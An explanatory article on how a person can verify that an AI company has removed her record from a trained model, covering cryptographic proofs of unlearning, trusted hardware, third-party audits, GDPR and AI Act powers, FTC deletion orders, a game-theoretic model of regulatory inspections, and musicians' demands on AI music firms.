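Cryptography can replace the ordinary log with a proof that the provider ran an agreed program on data it had already committed to. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues explain that proving only the deletion step is not enough, because the provider might have trained the original model dishonestly or might put the record back after proving its deletion. Their protocol therefore covers every update from the creation of the model onwards.

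#### Fingerprints and short proofs

The protocol uses a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of Ana's summary would produce a different fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same one. A *hash chain* does this for a list by combining each new record with the fingerprint of everything before it:

c₁ = H(c₀, record 1), c₂ = H(c₁, record 2), c₃ = H(c₂, record 3)

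H is the hash function and c₀ is a fixed starting value. The last value is a fingerprint of the whole list. Publishing it creates a *commitment*. The provider hasn't revealed the records, but it can't change them later without changing the fingerprint.

The provider also needs to prove that it ran the agreed program, which it does using a *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). It translates the program into a long list of simple equations, called constraints, that only a correct run can satisfy. It then produces a short proof that it has a solution to these equations. A verifier can check the proof without seeing the training data or the model.

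#### From training to deletion

The protocol works as follows:

1. The provider and users agree on three programs, which create the model, train it on new records and unlearn old ones.
2. The provider keeps one list of hashed training records and another of hashed deleted records. It publishes a commitment made up of four fingerprints: one for each list, one for the model, and one for any other information that the programs need to save.
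3. Whenever the provider adds records, it publishes a new commitment and a *proof of training*. This proves that it updated the model with the agreed program, left the list of deleted records unchanged, and didn't train on anything in that list.
4. When Ana requests deletion, the provider moves her record's hash from the training list to the deleted list and runs the unlearning program. It then publishes another commitment and a *proof of unlearning*, which shows that it made both changes correctly.
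5. The provider sends Ana the values she needs to find her record in the chain of deleted records.

The last step proves that her record is absent from the training list by proving that it is in the deleted list. This works because the SNARK has already proved that the two lists share no records. The deleted list is usually much shorter, so it is quicker to search.

Suppose the chain of deleted records had the value c₇ before Ana's request, and the provider then added her record followed by two others with hashes x and y. The provider sends her c₇, x and y. She hashes her own record to get a, then calculates H(H(H(c₇, a), x), y). If the result matches the published fingerprint of the deleted list, her record is in the list.

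Ana also has to check the SNARK proof against the old and new commitments, and somebody has to check later updates to make sure her record isn't added back. Eisenhofer and colleagues say a majority of honest users can do this, or an auditor can do it for everyone. Users would also need a way to report an invalid proof and have the provider penalised.

The protocol assumes that users submit their own records, each labelled with the user's identity. Ana's record came from a hospital, so she would need the exact text and label the company stored, because even a missing comma would give her the wrong hash.

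#### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues timed the proofs on a server with 256 GB of memory, using 100 made-up records with ten features each and three passes through the data. The table shows how long it took to prove and check the training of four models.

| Model | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
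| Neural network with 2 hidden units | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network with 4 hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has only about 50 parameters, and proving its training took almost five seconds for each time the program used a record. At that rate, three passes through 5,000 records would take about 20 hours, even with only ten numbers per record. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that proving time for linear regression grew in proportion to dataset size.

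For linear regression, they also timed the deletion of ten of the 100 records. Proving a full retraining took 4 minutes 58 seconds. *Amnesiac unlearning*, which subtracts the parameter changes the provider saved for each deleted record during training, took 2 minutes 18 seconds. A form of gradient ascent took 53 seconds. Ana's part in finding her record in the chain took less than a second with any method.

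The faster proofs are for approximate methods, so they establish less about a record's influence. For example, amnesiac unlearning removes the changes that a record made directly to the model's parameters, but those changes also affected later updates from other records. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024) notes that many approximate algorithms don't remove all of a record's influence even when the provider follows them faithfully. Proving retraining is slower, but once Ana knows that the company retrained correctly on a list without her record, she doesn't need a separate test of that record's influence.

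Eisenhofer and colleagues reduced checking time to under a second with another version of their proof system, but producing a proof of training then took about 34 minutes. The user also needed about eight minutes for a one-time setup.

#### Keeping deletions private and minibatches random

In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise the public list of deleted records because it reveals how many records the provider deleted and where they were in the dataset. Removing records also changes the equations, so the provider has to compile them again. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' experiments, compilation took up to 49 minutes.

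The *zkUnlearner* design leaves the committed dataset unchanged and gives each record a hidden bit b, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if its owner has asked for deletion. The provider then retrains using

average gradient = (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + bₙgₙ) ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

where g is the gradient for each record. A record whose bit is 0 contributes nothing. The owner checks and signs the commitment to the bits for their own records. At each new deletion, the provider has to combine the new bits with the old ones using a logical AND, so 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 1 become 1, 0, 0, 1. A bit that has become 0 can't return to 1.

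A proof that the provider trained correctly on each minibatch doesn't show that it selected the minibatches fairly. *zkUnlearner* requires the provider to select them with a *verifiable random function*, which produces a random-looking number and a proof that the provider calculated it correctly. Wang and colleagues say that Eisenhofer and colleagues' framework works only when each training step uses the whole dataset. That appears to be wrong, because Eisenhofer and colleagues' experiments used one record per step, and their design can derive the random order from a seed in the agreed settings. The criticism does apply if the provider can influence the seed.

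### A proof from trusted hardware

Hardware can do the same job without turning every calculation into equations. *Proof of Unlearning*, by Weng, Yao and colleagues, uses Intel's SGX technology, which reserves a protected area of memory called an *enclave*. If the hardware works as intended, even the computer's owner can't alter a program running there. The processor can also sign a statement, called an *attestation*, that identifies the program and data in the enclave. Others can verify the attestation through Intel.

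The design uses SISA, in which the provider trains each shard's sub-model on one slice of data at a time and saves a copy after each slice. If a shard has six slices and Ana's record is in the fifth, the provider can return to the copy saved after the fourth and retrain from there. If her record is in the first slice, the provider has to retrain the sub-model from the start.

The process has two phases:

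- *Setup.* The data owner uploads the records with a fingerprint of them, and agrees on a training program and starting model with the provider. The enclave trains the model and publishes the model's fingerprint. The owner then submits a test input and receives a prediction, with a signed statement that this model produced it.
- *Deletion.* The enclave removes the record from its list of permitted records, discards every saved sub-model that the record influenced, and retrains them. It publishes the new model's fingerprint. The owner submits another test input and checks that the signed prediction comes from the new model.

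Without the setup phase, a provider could demonstrate a deletion on another model that had never trained on the data. The signed predictions address the risk that the provider retrains correctly but leaves the old model in service. Users are unlikely to check every prediction, so Weng and colleagues add a second enclave that monitors the first and reports any failures.

They tested the design on a shopping dataset with 280,367 training records in five shards, but ran only one shard through the enclave. That shard's records took up 133 MB, more than the 94 MB or so of protected memory in a widely used version of SGX. The enclave therefore stored the records outside and kept a compact set of fingerprints inside to check each record as it was loaded. This needed only about 3 MB more storage than ordinary SISA. Looking up a record took 0.035 microseconds, about 360 times faster than with a more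 conventional tree of hashes. The two-layer network was 95.14% accurate before the deletion, and removing one record made no obvious difference.

This experiment is much larger than Eisenhofer and colleagues could manage with SNARKs, but the enclave requires more trust. Ana would have to trust Intel and assume that the enclave's programs have no bugs. Weng and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, in which someone extracts secrets by observing effects such as memory use. Their enclave runs on an ordinary processor, but large models need graphics processors. An enclave can hand work to an outside graphics processor and check samples of the results. Weng and colleagues leave open how well this would work for unlearning, partly because some checks require rounding that could affect accuracy.

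### Proofs for language models

No one has yet made a full proof of training practical for a model like the one that drafts discharge summaries. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months. *ZK-APEX* (2025) also describes SNARK proofs of full retraining as impractical. It instead offers proofs for an approximate method of removing information from models that clients have customised with their own data.

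Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving training out. Their method proves how well a finished model predicts a text that an auditor chooses:

1. The auditor and provider fix what they will measure, such as the model's loss on a text.
2. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's parameters.
3. The auditor selects the texts and sends them to the provider.
4. The provider calculates the loss and proves that the committed model produced it, without revealing the parameters.

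They report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second for 512 tokens. These times cover a language model's main operations, benchmarked separately, so a complete proof could take longer.

This could make a comparison test much harder to fake. Suppose the company had committed to the original model before Ana's request and to the updated model afterwards. It could prove that the total loss on her 400-token summary was 140 in the original model and 940 in the updated one. The log-probability gap would be (940 − 140) ÷ 400, or 2.0, and the auditor wouldn't have to trust the company's arithmetic or see either model. With 100 retained summaries as controls, the company would need 202 proofs, which would take a little under three hours at 50 seconds each.

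The result would still be only a measured difference, and the proof doesn't establish which data the company used for training. Having the company commit to the model before the auditor picks the texts is meant to stop it from tailoring the model to the test. That helps less here, because the company already knows from Ana's request which summary the auditor will examine. The auditor can still keep the controls and any reworded questions secret until the company has committed.

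The provider proves the calculation on a copy of the model with its parameters rounded to whole numbers. The company would have to show that this copy behaves closely enough to the model the hospitals use that rounding couldn't account for the gap.

### What a proof leaves open

No one can verify training later unless the provider committed to its data at the time. The company in Ana's case didn't, so it can't now prove how it made the original model. If it retrained from scratch, it could start the proofs then and show that the new model came from a list without her summary. As with any retrained reference for a fine-tuned model, the proofs wouldn't cover the data used to train the base model.

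#### Undisclosed copies

The proofs apply only to the data and models in the protocol. The company could prove that it had removed Ana's summary from one model but still keep the original model, store the file on another computer, or use it to train an undisclosed model. Weng and colleagues explicitly state that their design does not cover copies of data or models. Eisenhofer and colleagues consider proving secure erasure a difficult problem in its own right. They suggest that combining such a proof with theirs could spare users from checking every later update, since the provider would no longer have the record to put back.

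#### Near-duplicates

Both protocols remove particular records. If the retain set contains a referral letter that repeats most of Ana's summary, the proof is still valid because the letter has a different hash. Under Eisenhofer and colleagues' scheme, even an exact copy can remain if another user submitted it, because each hash covers the user's identity as well as the text.

Wang and colleagues call records that have nearly the same effect on training *gradient replicas*. They point out that random minibatches don't help, since any minibatch containing the replica can preserve the deleted record's influence. They propose that the provider also prove how similar the update from each record in a minibatch is to the update from the deleted record, and flag any record whose update is too similar. A flag wouldn't be enough to decide what to do with a record, which might be another copy of Ana's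 summary or might belong to a different patient with the same illness who doesn't want it deleted.

#### The model in service

Eisenhofer and colleagues leave it to *verifiable inference* to establish which model is in use. In verifiable inference, the provider proves that a particular answer came from a committed model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) similarly treats the proof of unlearning as one step in a longer chain that also covers data, training and inference. The commitments have to match from one step to the next, or the provider could substitute a different model between steps.

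Weng and colleagues' signed predictions already connect the updated model to the answers it gives. But Ana doesn't use the model, so a hospital would have to check the signatures on its draft summaries for her. Those signatures would cover only the answers the hospital received, so the company could still run the original model for another customer.

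## Could an auditor or regulator make the comparison for users?

Ana could leave the checking to an auditor that sees both models and tells her only the result. She wouldn't need an API account, saved answers or other patients' summaries, and an auditor with legal powers could also look for models that the company hadn't disclosed. But she would have to find an auditor with the necessary access and a reason to use it for her.

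### A third party that tries to recover the record

Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024), in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning*, propose an arrangement of this kind for image classifiers, which they call UnlearnGuard. The auditor tries to reconstruct a training image from the model's parameters, once before the deletion and once after it. Suppose Carla, the photographer in the Athena example, had never marked her pictures. She could still do the following:

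1. Carla sends one of her photographs to the auditor and asks whether it can be recovered from the model.
2. The auditor obtains the original model from the provider, reconstructs as many training images as it can, and compares them with the photograph. It answers yes if any of them is similar enough.
3. Carla asks the provider to delete the photograph, and the provider updates the model.
4. She asks the auditor again, and the auditor repeats the test on the updated model.
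5. If the answers are yes and then no, Carla concludes that the provider carried out the deletion. If both are yes, she concludes that it didn't.

The published procedure doesn't specify a verdict when the first check returns no. Xu and colleagues describe that check as optional, but as with Athena, a no from the final check means little without it. The auditor only needs to save the first answer, so the provider doesn't have to keep the original model for a later comparison.

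The reconstruction relies on a mathematical result about idealised training. For a classifier with two labels, written as +1 and −1, long training brings the parameters, apart from their overall scale, towards a weighted sum over the training images:

parameters = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ

Here y is an image's label, g is the gradient of the model's output for that image, and λ is a weight that can't be negative. The auditor knows the parameters but not the images, so it adjusts a large set of candidate images and weights until the resulting sum is close to the real parameters. It then adjusts the images again to make the model more confident about them, while keeping each pixel close to its earlier value.

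An image that the model classifies comfortably has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to this sum. The second adjustment helps with only some of these images. In one experiment on handwritten digits, about 255 of apparently 500 training images had a reconstruction with a structural similarity above 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical. Xu and colleagues consider that enough to show part of the original.

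Tests of the scheme used four collections of small images, with full retraining as the deletion method. Similarity fell sharply for the deleted images and stayed high for the retained ones, while membership inference showed no significant change for either group. The auditor could still recover training images after the provider removed a random 20% of the parameters in each layer or trained the model further. It could also recover deleted images if the provider later trained on them again, which would help catch a provider that restored the data after passing an audit.

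The scheme needs more work before an auditor could use it. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the auditor would give a wrong verdict, and handwritten digits look so alike that a weak match might come from someone else's image. To check one person's photograph, the auditor also reconstructs many other people's. The scheme was tested only on images, and it depends on changing pixels gradually, which has no simple equivalent for the words of a discharge summary. For Ana, an auditor would do better to calculate the log-probability gap.

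### What the auditor has to be given

UnlearnGuard assumes that the provider hands over the right model when the auditor asks. With a dishonest provider, the auditor also needs evidence of which model customers are using. For Ana's case, the auditor would need at least the following:

| What the auditor receives | Why it is needed | How the auditor could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters or log-probabilities from both models | To measure the change | Extract deleted text or copy a valuable model |
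| Ana's summary and proof that it is hers | To test the right record | Reveal her diagnosis |
| Summaries from the same hospital, both retained and never used | To calibrate the test | Read other patients' records |
| Records of which model is in service | To connect the result to what the hospitals use | Learn about the company's customers |

Tang and colleagues showed that even an auditor that follows the rules learns something about the people in the retain set. If the auditor tells Ana only the verdict, she doesn't learn that information, but the auditor still does.

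She also can't check the verdict, so she has to trust the auditor's competence as well as its honesty. Someone could test that competence by sending the auditor pairs of models whose history is known, including pairs in which nobody deleted anything. The auditor should also be able to answer "inconclusive" if even the original model shows no trace of her summary. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to fail it. A public authority wouldn't have that problem, but it would need a legal basis for the inspection.

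### Whether European law reaches the model

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, entitles people to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied or when the processing was unlawful. The right has exceptions, including some for freedom of expression and some research. The article doesn't mention trained models, so whether it applies to a model depends on whether the model contains personal data.

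The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. As the EDPB (2025) summarised the test in slides for a later webinar, a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it, either directly or through queries. The GDPR applies only to personal data, so Article 17 gives Ana no claim against a model that passes this test.

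The EDPB's test is a different standard from matching a retrained reference. Suppose the updated model gives Ana's summary an average log-probability of −1.1 and the reference gives it −1.6. Her record probably still influences the updated model, but if no realistic attack could recover anything about her, the model could legally count as anonymous. An auditor applying this test would therefore mainly try to extract her data from the updated model, and wouldn't strictly need the original.

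CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a law firm's summary, lists the remedies available to authorities if a company developed a model unlawfully: fines, temporary limits on processing, erasing some or all of the dataset, and retraining the model. Velli (2024) notes that the Opinion also restates people's right under Article 17 to request erasure of unlawfully processed data. An order to retrain would suit Ana best, because retraining without her summary is exact unlearning. She would still need someone to confirm that the company had done it.

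#### The 2026 draft guidelines

The EDPB returned to the subject in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on July 7. It took comments until October 30, so the text may still change. The draft concerns data that companies collect from websites and wouldn't directly cover summaries from a hospital, but it indicates what regulators expect of a model that has already learned from sensitive data.

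According to *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the EDPB expects controls throughout a model's life. Companies should delete sensitive data from their datasets immediately after collection and use measures such as output filters once the model is running. Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* includes unlearning among the safeguards. A company could adopt several of these measures without changing an existing model, since output filters only suppress what the model produces.

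Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, criticises the draft for borrowing a rule that the EU's Court of Justice made for search engines. The court gave search engines some flexibility over sensitive data because they can remove a result about a person on request, and anyone can verify the removal. Privacy World argues that nothing comparable is possible with a trained model, since the company can only filter its output.

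That goes too far as a technical claim, because a company can retrain without one person's data if it is willing to pay. The point about verification is stronger. Ana can check that a search engine has removed a result by repeating the search, but she can't tell by repeating a question to a model whether the company deleted her record or filtered the answer.

### Who is allowed to inspect

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, Ana can ask whether the company is processing her personal data and receive a copy of it, along with details such as its source and the purposes of the processing. This could help her get the exact text of the summary if the company still has it. But the GDPR doesn't entitle her to a copy of the model to test. Under the same article, the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so the company could object that its model contains trade secrets and possibly other patients'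 data.

In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict over automated credit scoring. If a company believes that explaining an automated decision would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person who asked may see. The ruling does not address deletion tests, but an audit in which only the auditor sees the models follows the same principle.

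National data protection authorities already have most of the powers such an auditor would need. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can carry out audits, demand information, enter premises and order erasure. Ana can complain to her authority, which must investigate to an appropriate extent and tell her the outcome. The company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles, so Ana doesn't have to prove a violation before the authority can question the company.

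None of this obliges the authority to compare two models. It could accept the company's written account of its deletion procedure as sufficient. People also use the right to erasure heavily, and in its February 2026 report on a coordinated review of that right, the EDPB described it as a frequent source of complaints and identified obstacles to implementing it fully. An authority with many complaints about ordinary databases may have little time for an experiment on one discharge summary.

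The European Commission has wider technical access to some models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts to do the work.

However, the Commission can use this power only to check compliance with the AI Act or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. It does not require them to delete an individual's record on request. The Commission might discover a failed deletion during an evaluation, but Ana has no right to make it look for one. The company's model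 may also be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

### Deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to destroy whole models. Its 2021 order against Everalbum is the closest to an unlearning case. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company kept them and that it used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent.

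The order gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete facial data it held without consent, along with any models or algorithms it had developed using the improperly obtained data. It had to confirm these deletions to the FTC in written statements sworn under penalty of perjury. The order didn't require an outside test.

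Later orders relied on the same kind of proof. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children through a weight-loss app, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to do the same with models built from facial recognition images from its shops. It also had to tell outside companies to delete the images they had received.

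Destroying a model avoids the question of how much influence a record still has, and leaves no updated model to compare with the original. But the company is then claiming that it no longer stores the model, which no test of a model can verify. The threat of prosecution may be a better safeguard in that situation than a technical audit. The threat would be less useful in Ana's case, since an honest employee could swear that the company had run its unlearning method without knowing that the method had failed.

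These orders also settled cases that the FTC chose to bring over companies' conduct as a whole. They don't give an individual a way to demand a check on one record.

### How strictly should a regulator inspect?

Any authority has to decide how many inspections it can afford. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an auditor and a provider. The provider chooses how thoroughly to delete, measured by the ε used in formal certificates, which ranges from 0 for complete deletion to infinity for ignoring the request. The auditor chooses m, the number of tests. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

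Stricter deletion damages the provider's model. Lin and colleagues represent the damage as

damage = G × η² ÷ ε

where η is the share of the training data that people want deleted and G depends on the model. If the provider halves ε, the damage doubles. If the share of deleted data doubles, the damage quadruples.

The provider fails the audit if it fails any one of the tests. In the main version of the model, the chance of that is

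chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m × ε)

Detection is more likely when the auditor runs more tests or the provider deletes less thoroughly. A provider that fails pays a fine, p, and must delete the data again to a minimum standard. The auditor pays c for each test. It values thorough deletion and its income from fines after costs, and can weight the two differently.

If the auditor expects a particular ε, its best number of tests is

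m = ln(p × ε ÷ c) ÷ ε

provided that ε is greater than c/p. Otherwise, the expected income from fines doesn't cover the cost of testing, and the auditor does nothing. The table applies the formula to a fine worth 20 times the cost of a test.

| Provider's choice of ε | Best number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 90% |
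| 1.00 | 3.0 | 95% |

The number of tests rises and then falls because a poor deletion is easy to detect. The auditor can treat a fractional number as an average over many audits.

According to the paper's main result, the provider deletes less thoroughly as people ask for more data to be deleted, because compliance costs it more. As requests grow, the auditor should run more tests if fines are low or requests are few, but fewer if fines are high and requests already cover a large share of the data, since each test is then more likely to find a violation.

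In the simulations, the number of tests began to fall once requests covered 4.5% of the training data with a fine of 20, or 3.7% with a fine of 30. Ana's summary is one of several thousand, perhaps 0.02% of the data. If only a few other patients had made requests, the recommended number of tests would rise as more requests came in.

In the simulations, raising the fine improved deletion sharply at first, but the benefit levelled off once the fine was about twice the cost of a single test.

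#### Announcing the inspections

Lin and colleagues also consider an auditor that announces the number of tests before the provider decides how thoroughly to delete. The auditor's total payoff is always higher with announced tests than with surprise inspections, because it can anticipate the provider's response when choosing the number. In the simulations, the provider was better off too.

Having an auditor make the comparison doesn't necessarily help Ana. If the auditor cares enough about its net income from fines, it announces fewer tests, and the provider deletes less thoroughly. Both save money, but more of her record's influence remains in the model. An auditor whose budget was separate from its fines would have less reason to reduce testing.

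#### Assumptions behind the result

The detection formula assumes the auditor has the most powerful test the theory allows and the tests make independent errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on the same model may make the same mistakes. If so, running seven tests would be less informative than the formula implies.

Counting any failed test as a violation is also harsh on honest providers. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, a provider that had deleted everything would still fail at least one of seven independent tests about 7% of the time. The simulations set the minimum standard at an ε of 0.1, but in the table a provider at exactly that level would face a 50% chance of a fine. A real regulator would need a test that separates acceptable deletions from unacceptable ones, and a way for providers to challenge the result.

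Lin and colleagues checked the assumed relationship between deletion and accuracy on a small classifier trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. They also compared their predictions with practice in the EU and China. They describe fines in the EU as mild, with some countries increasing their audits, and fines in China as steeper, with new rules requiring fewer audits. This comparison only weakly supports their predictions, because those audits cover the handling of personal data in general and the two legal systems differ in many other ways. The game is most useful for showing that the number of inspections alone is a poor measure of how well a regulator is protecting people.

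### Rights holders who want evidence

Musicians have begun to ask AI companies for the same kind of evidence that Ana wants. A musician who licenses recordings for training may want to withdraw them later, and can at least negotiate the terms beforehand. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* advises musicians to ask how a company would prove that it had removed their music, whether anyone had independently tested the process, and who would pay for the removal. It also suggests asking whether the company will keep a musician's recordings in a separate training set, which might make them easier to remove later.

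Chris Castle, who launched the Machine Unlearning Research Hub to inform musicians about the subject, warns them about the wording of such contracts. He says that a promise to remove works from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them (Houghton, 2026, *Can AI Unlearn Music?*). The technology for removing works is also at an early stage. *No Encore* presents only preliminary results from what it describes as the first application of unlearning to a text-to-music model.

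Some companies already offer removal services. Musical AI, described in Global News' *Fixing the mess of AI-generated music*, says it can calculate how much each training recording influenced a generated song and help artists take down works they own. That calculation could help an artist decide what to remove, but it isn't evidence that a model has forgotten a recording.

The AI music company Suno is a more concrete case, although it claims to have retrained its models, not to have made them unlearn particular songs. Universal Music Group and Sony Music are suing Suno over the recordings it used to train earlier models. On September 9, 2026, Suno launched its v6 models and retired the previous ones. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide, in *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), that the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data,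 with none from Universal or Sony.

If Brody's account is right, v6 never trained directly on the disputed recordings. But the report doesn't mention any outside check, and a comparison test would help little. Suno changed the licensed music, the technology and the training data at the same time, so the new model's responses could differ from the old one's in almost every way. Ordinary customers also can't make new comparisons, because the earlier models have been retired.

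The old recordings could also have influenced v6 less directly. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno used technical knowledge and user preferences gathered from its earlier models. Suno produces two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. Users were presumably choosing between songs from models trained on the disputed recordings, so v6 may have learned from the recordings' effects without being trained on them. This influence is probably much weaker than that of direct training, but a list of the audio files used for v6 wouldn't reveal it.

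The best evidence for the claim that Universal's and Sony's recordings are absent would be the training data and the records of how Suno used it. Litigation can give rights holders access to both. In the separate case against Suno's competitor Udio, the plaintiffs could inspect training data in a secure room, on designated computers without internet access, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio asks court to seal the size of its AI training data*. Udio also asked the court to keep the size of its dataset secret.

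That arrangement lets a company's opponents examine sensitive material without taking it away, and an auditor could inspect Ana's company under similar conditions. The record labels got it through a copyright lawsuit they had the money to pursue. Ana would probably have to persuade a regulator to inspect the company for her.
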